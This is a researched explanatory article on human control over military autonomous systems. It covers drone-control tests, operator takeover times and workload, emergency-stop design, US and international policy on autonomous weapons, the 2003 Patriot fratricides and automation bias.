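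The test followed a demonstration in October 2025, described in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, in which an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an older uncrewed jet over Nevada. Air Data News adds that each aircraft carried a software-defined radio and that the F-22 had an extra system through which outside software could reach the pilot. An F-22 pilot without this equipment could not have given the orders. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*, which appears to cover the same demonstration, describes the pilot as a supervisor who could step in but did not have to approve every action.

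The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres or simulated tasks the YFQ-44A performed in 2026, or what autonomy software it ran, as Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* points out. Shield AI later counted the flight among its milestones, so the software was probably its Hivemind. The public accounts also leave out details that matter more for human control than the manoeuvres do: how long the drone took to respond, whether the pilot cancelled an order partway through, and whether someone on the ground could have taken over. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and interrupted communications among the things the Air Force still has to test.

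An order is also a weak override. If the mission autonomy misinterprets "attack from the north", the pilot can send "turn back", but the same software has to interpret that order too. A more dependable design would send a few commands, such as "climb and go home", straight to the flight autonomy. The Air Force hasn't said whether the YFQ-44A has such commands.

### Whether takeover is fast enough

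While a person notices a problem and reacts, the machine keeps moving:

distance = speed × (link delay + reaction time)

A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres during a half-second link delay and the remote operator's 1.5-second reaction, then about another 10 metres while braking on dry dirt. Half a second is a realistic delay for a link through a high-orbit satellite, because the video and the command must each travel about 72,000 km up and back down, and each trip takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light.

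A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is realistic only for someone who is already watching. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at 70 mph and asked them at intervals to take control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 when they were reading. Nothing dangerous was happening, so they had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, found an average of about 2.7 seconds across 129 studies, many of which involved more urgent situations. People were slower if they held a phone or tablet and faster if they had already been through a takeover.

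With the half-second delay included, those times correspond to these distances:

| Person | Total time | Vehicle at 10 m/s | Jet at 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and ready | 2.0 s | 20 m | 400 m |
| Average of the 129 studies | 3.2 s | 32 m | 640 m |
| Median driver who was reading | 6.6 s | 66 m | 1,320 m |
| Slowest driver | 26.2 s | 262 m | 5,240 m |

The figures are only a rough guide, since the drivers had a steering wheel in front of them and could see the road. Remote operators have to work out which vehicle needs help and what is around it, so they will probably be slower. They might be faster if watching one vehicle is their only job, though boredom could slow them down over time.

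Takeover can therefore work for a slow vehicle with an attentive operator and clear ground ahead, but it can't save a soldier who stands up from the grass five metres in front of the hull. Only an onboard monitor might prevent that collision.

In air combat, even a pilot aboard may be too slow to take over. Two jets 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 mph meet in about 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot who took 1.5 seconds to react would press the switch too late. The X-62A's safety pilots never needed their switch in a dogfight, but it would not have helped with a mistake in the last second before the jets passed. Safety in that second depended on the planned separation, the automatic trips and the pilots' readiness to intervene earlier.

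### How many machines one person can supervise

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulator in which each person monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and reassigned them to new targets. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Performance tended to fall once people were busy more than about 70% of the time.

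Twelve missiles do not translate into 12 tanks. The missiles flew themselves, nobody had to bring them home, and the participants didn't have a fighter to fly. The 70% figure is more useful because it can apply to other machines:

share of time busy = number of machines × time per request / time between requests from each

Suppose each CCA needs ten seconds of attention every minute. Two would take up a third of a person's time and four would take up two-thirds, which is close to the limit for someone with no other duties. New Atlas describes a plan for 1,000 CCAs and 500 crewed fighters, or two drones per fighter. If flying and fighting already take up half of a pilot's time, two drones would bring the total to 83%. The Air Force would then have to make the drones need attention less often or put a second person in the cockpit. The October flight, with one drone and one pilot, is not enough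 to show which of these changes it will need.

Averages also understate peak demand on operators, because machines in the same place tend to need help at the same time. If ten supply vehicles run into the same smoke and each needs 20 seconds of one operator's attention, the last one waits three minutes before the operator looks at it. This happened to Waymo on a large scale during the power cut. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, notes that the surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline for firefighters and police. An ambush would cause a similar surge in a military control room, and an enemy could create one deliberately by blocking several routes at once.

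### An emergency stop that the enemy can use

An enemy can attack any channel that a friendly operator uses to stop a vehicle. A vehicle with a command stop keeps driving until it receives a message to halt, so jamming prevents the operator from stopping it. A dead man's stop requires a steady stream of "carry on" messages and halts the vehicle when they cease, so an enemy can bring the vehicle to a halt by jamming them.

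Codes that prove who sent a message can defeat forged commands, and a number that increases with every message prevents an enemy from reusing a recorded "halt" command. Neither helps against jamming that drowns out a "carry on" command. If the enemy captures a working control station, the codes offer no protection against its commands until someone notices and cancels the station's keys.

To choose between the two kinds, it helps to put rough numbers on them. Suppose a jammer breaks the link five times on a supply run, for a minute each time. With a dead man's stop, the vehicle halts five times. If the enemy has a 4% chance of destroying it at each halt, the risk for the trip is:

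1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%

With a command stop, the vehicle drives for five minutes while nobody can halt it. If its software makes one mistake requiring a remote stop every 100 hours, the chance of such a mistake in those five minutes is about 0.08%, or one in 1,200 trips. In a war, the command stop looks better on a road with few people on it. The dead man's stop is clearly better on a training range, where soldiers are all around and a halt delays the vehicle by only a minute.

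An army could fit both and let commanders choose, with the dead man's stop as the default. Commanders would also have to tell the infantry which one they had chosen, because soldiers used to a vehicle that halts when its link drops may step in front of one that keeps moving.

Commands that can stop a whole fleet need the most protection. Waymo can now send instructions to all its cars during a regional power cut, which would have helped during the one in December 2025. On a battlefield, an enemy who gained access to such a channel could halt every vehicle at once. Separate keys for each platoon would limit the damage, but they would slow a commander who urgently needed to stop every platoon.

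A stop button on the hull works without a radio link and lets a soldier beside the vehicle stop it quickly. An enemy soldier who got that close could press it too, but he could probably also put an explosive charge under the track.

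## Human authority over weapon release

Human control over a machine's weapons is separate from control over its movement. An attack has several steps, and a person may carry out only one or two of them, but armed forces often reduce human control over weapons to a phrase such as "a human in the loop".

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is an attack on a particular target, from detecting it to hitting it or calling the attack off. The table shows how people and software probably share the steps on a CCA and on a ground robot with a remotely operated machine gun. The US Air Force has not published a full breakdown for its CCAs, so parts of the CCA column are inferences.

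| Step | CCA with a radar-guided missile | Ground robot with a machine gun |
|---|---|---|
| Find: detect an object | Software, using the jet's sensors or tracks from other aircraft | The operator, watching video; software may highlight movement |
| Identify: work out what it is | Mostly software; the pilot sees a symbol on a display | The operator, from the video |
| Select: choose it as the target | The pilot, perhaps from a list that software has ranked | The operator |
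| Authorise: permit the attack | The pilot or another operator | The operator, under a commander's orders |
| Release: fire | Software, within limits the pilot has set | The operator, by remote trigger |
| Guide: steer the weapon | The missile, with updates from an aircraft | Nobody, because bullets are unguided |
| Abort: call it off | The pilot, before release; doubtful afterwards | The operator stops firing, if the link works |

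Selecting a target is easy to confuse with authorising an attack on it. A sergeant might select a truck and still need a captain's permission to fire at it.

A mistake is much harder to correct once the weapon has been fired. At an average of 900 metres per second, a missile takes about 44 seconds to cover 40 kilometres. The American AIM-120 receives updates on the target's position for much of its flight, then switches on its own radar. A pilot who notices a mistake after ten seconds can stop the updates, but the missile may still attack whatever its radar finds. A machine gun's bullets arrive within a second or two, but the operator can reconsider between bursts.

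### The YFQ-44A's live missile and digital target

In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", which existed only as data. According to its statement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator". Gen. Dale White, who oversees the service's critical weapons programmes, says in the statement that such tests show the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

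A human can decide whether to attack a target and leave the software to decide exactly when to fire. Suppose a pilot approves firing one missile at one particular aircraft, from no more than 40 kilometres away, within the next minute. The software then turns the jet, prepares the missile, waits for a good shot and fires. US policy on autonomous weapons expressly allows software to handle the timing if an operator has selected the target.

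The pilot's decision means less as the limits get wider:

| Permission | What the software decides | Category under US policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Fire now at this aircraft" | Nothing beyond the mechanics | Semi-autonomous |
| "Attack this aircraft within a minute" | The position and moment of the shot | Semi-autonomous |
| "Attack the four aircraft in that formation" | The order and timing too | Semi-autonomous |
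| "Attack any fighter of this model in this area for 20 minutes" | Which aircraft to attack, and how many | Autonomous |

The last permission is different in kind because the operator approves a model of aircraft, which is a class of targets, rather than a particular aircraft. The Air Force hasn't published the limits it used, but only the first three rows are consistent with its promise that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons".

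Permission also goes out of date. If the jet's sensors lose the target after the pilot approves the attack, the software may later pick up a different aircraft nearby. The expected number of other aircraft within the target's reach is:

other aircraft = density × π × (target speed × time since contact)²

Ten seconds after the sensors lose track of a target flying at 250 metres per second, it could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of its last known position. After a minute, it could be anywhere within 15 kilometres. If there is one other aircraft per 1,000 square kilometres, the expected number of other aircraft in that area rises from 0.02 to 0.7. Permission to fire should therefore expire soon after the sensors lose track of the target, unless the jet can identify it again.

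Jamming raises a similar problem. The Air Force says that the operator maintains command and control "at all times", but nobody can guarantee that over a radio link. It hasn't said what the jet does if the link breaks after the pilot approves an attack but before the missile launches.

The test was good evidence about releasing a missile from this aircraft. Earlier flights had carried inert missiles, and the Air Force had checked in simulation that the jet carried out operators' commands precisely. But the test was very weak evidence about identifying targets, because nobody had to tell a digital target from an airliner or a friendly jet.

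### Missile firings by the MQ-28 and the Kizilelma

Uncrewed jets from two other countries had already destroyed real flying targets. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 shot down a target drone with an AIM-120 over the Woomera range in South Australia. Boeing said a crewed F/A-18F supplied the target data, while an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft took charge of the MQ-28 and authorised the shot. The person who gave consent was in a different aircraft from both the sensor and the missile. This arrangement can work well if both crews have the same picture of the sky, but it needs two working links.

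Turkey's Kizilelma, built by the drone maker Baykar, shot down a jet-powered target off the Black Sea coast in November 2025, using its own radar and a Turkish Gökdoğan missile. It is less clear who gave consent, but it was probably one of the operators who supervise the aircraft from the ground. This firing and the American test both took place in cleared airspace, which made identifying the target much easier than it would be in a war.

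### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

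The glossary doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, the US government said that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that such judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander who decides to switch on a missile-defence battery in a certain place for a certain period may have exercised enough judgment, even if the battery then selects each target.

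A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons with a human supervisor who can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a type of tank is not.

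Many homing missiles that lock on after launch still count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. An AIM-120 should normally qualify, but the condition is harder to meet in crowded airspace.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for more instructions.

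Some weapons need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging objects such as missiles rather than people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

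An uncrewed tank could therefore have a supervised system that shoots down incoming missiles without anyone's consent, and the three officials would not have to review it. The microwave weapon on the Leonidas truck might also be exempt from review, since it disables drones with radio energy.

The directive doesn't require a human to approve every shot. US policy would allow a jet that hunted for its own targets if the senior officials approved it and it passed the usual legal review. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The Air Force's promise about CCAs is stricter than the directive, so the Air Force could drop the promise without breaking the directive.

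Whether a jet counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what its makers intend. New mission software could move it from the first category to the second overnight, with no visible change to the aircraft. That change would need senior review. So would an update to an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differed "substantially". The text doesn't define that term, though a Pentagon working group can advise. If engineers retrain a weapon's software every few weeks, then under a lenient reading the original approval would cover software that nobody had reviewed.

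Outsiders can't easily check how strictly officials apply these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The definitions are also disputed. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

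### The 2026 targeting doctrine, presidential memo and defence bill

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

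The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any weapon. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but contains none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". That may be true of current practice, but the doctrine is about future practice, and Directive 3000.09 already allows the human's role to be limited to monitoring.

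On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year (CSIS). The Pentagon had still not released a new version in late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. No replacement appears to have become public since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

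Congress could also change the rules through the annual defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted. Judging by Defense Daily, Congress had not finished the bill in early December, so none of the committee's proposals on autonomous weapons are law yet.

Compliance with the existing guidance is uneven. For a report of 14 October, GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once troops were using it. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so these results can't be generalised to every project.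 The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### Britain, China and the UN talks

Britain said in a 2022 policy statement that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. Like the American wording, this doesn't require a person to approve each shot. People could instead set limits during design or planning, if that is enough for the situation.

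China has called since 2018 for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly, as weapons that, among other features, operate without human intervention from start to finish and cannot be stopped. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, which humans would have to be able to suspend at any time. A jet that picked its own targets but had a working off switch would probably fall outside the Chinese ban, though under US policy it would count as autonomous and normally need senior review.

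Countries have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In early September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries' opposition made agreement doubtful. A group of government experts later agreed on elements of a possible instrument. But IANS reports that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards from the draft, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI selects.

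The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The experts now have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had backed.

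The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. Its ban would affect ground robots more than jets. A robot that fired its machine gun at infantry without an operator's consent would be illegal, whereas a jet that attacked only uncrewed aircraft might be legal within set limits.

### Arguments for keeping consent with a person

The legal argument starts from duties that already bind every army. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). It is hard to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive without knowing who will be near the target.

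The risk of misidentifying a target is a much stronger reason to keep weapon release under human authority for ground robots than for jets. A soldier may be surrendering or wounded, and someone who looks like a soldier may be a farmer carrying a shovel. A detector trained to find armed people can easily get these cases wrong. A jet firing missiles far from any airliner is much easier to classify.

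The other main argument for requiring human consent is accountability. If a pilot approves an attack on a bus, investigators can ask what the pilot knew. If software chose the bus, the commander may reasonably have expected it to work, the programmers may never have foreseen the situation, and perhaps nobody meets the legal test for blame. But requiring consent can also make a scapegoat of the operator, who may be blamed for a software error after having only four seconds and a symbol on a screen to judge by.

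### Speed and lost links as arguments against consent

Speed is a convincing reason to fire without human consent only in some engagements. A rocket fired at a tank from 200 metres, at 300 metres per second, arrives in about two-thirds of a second. An alert operator could press a button in that time, but could hardly judge first whether the threat was real. Two jets 60 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second need 100 seconds to meet. If a pilot takes ten seconds to consent, the jets close by six kilometres. That delay could let an equal opponent fire first, but the pilot still has time to decide. The directive largely follows this distinction, since its exemptions cover defence against incoming weapons.

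Lost links are a better argument against requiring human consent for every shot, because an enemy can disarm the robot by jamming its link. Operators can partly solve this by choosing the target before the link breaks, as with Ukraine's TFL-1 guidance module. That works for a bridge or a parked radar vehicle but not for a target that appears later. For those later targets, an armed force has to either give up some attacks or let software select targets. A country losing a war might well let a jet's software do so deep in enemy airspace with no civilians nearby.

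Supporters of autonomy also point out that people make fatal mistakes. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. If software made fewer errors in realistic tests, requiring human identification would lead to more deaths. No armed force has yet published a comparison of human and software error rates for combat, and an adapting enemy could soon make one out of date.

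All these arguments depend on consent being a real check on the software. Experience with Patriot, an American air-defence system, suggests that it often isn't.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border was watching for Iraqi missiles when its software classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radar missile diving towards it. The battery queried the jet's identification equipment and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

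A person had authorised the launch, so this engagement would pass most tests for a human in the loop. But the crew had almost nothing to judge by except the software's classification. British investigators found that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radar missile were too broad. They also found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic. A call to a headquarters that knew about the returning Tornado might have prevented the launch.

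According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the original Directive 3000.09, nobody deliberately consented to the launch in the second case, on 2 April. The software reported an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired two missiles as soon as the launchers became available. They killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

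The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the largely automatic way of operating and the training that taught crews to trust the software. It also noted how rare real targets were. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. The share of its missile warnings that were false would be:

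false share = 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

Almost one warning in three would concern a friendly aircraft, but a crew told that the software is right 99.99% of the time would naturally trust its warnings. CCAs could face the same problem if they have to find a few enemy jets among many friendly ones.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students simulated flying tasks and provided only some of the students with a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice about 65% of the time, although they could see accurate gauges that contradicted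 it.

Students aren't fighter pilots, but training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a related simulator study, nearly all of the professional airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though their other instruments looked normal.

Experience with AI may help people judge how far to trust it. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for Directive 3000.09 when it was updated, asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from AI or humans. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, while those with more were better balanced. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not people making decisions under fire.

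Better software can even make the outcome worse if people check it less carefully. The number of wrong attacks is:

wrong attacks = proposals × share wrong × (1 − share of errors the person catches)

Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets:

| Software and reviewer | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older software, alert reviewer | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Better software, equally alert reviewer | 20 | 80% | 4 |
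| Better software, complacent reviewer | 20 | 30% | 14 |

Armed forces could judge whether requiring human consent is worthwhile by measuring the share of targeting errors that people catch. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. In exercises, testers could add false targets to the display of a fighter pilot supervising CCAs and count how many the pilot rejects while flying under realistic time pressure.

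The effect of requiring human consent will depend heavily on whether the person has information that the software lacks. A ground robot's operator can see on video that a supposed gunman is carrying a child. A CCA pilot 50 kilometres from the target may see only a symbol that the software has already labelled hostile. A radio call to a radar aircraft, or a picture from another sensor, would let the pilot check that label independently. Without such a check, requiring the pilot's consent would affect who is blamed for a mistake much more than which aircraft the missile hits.
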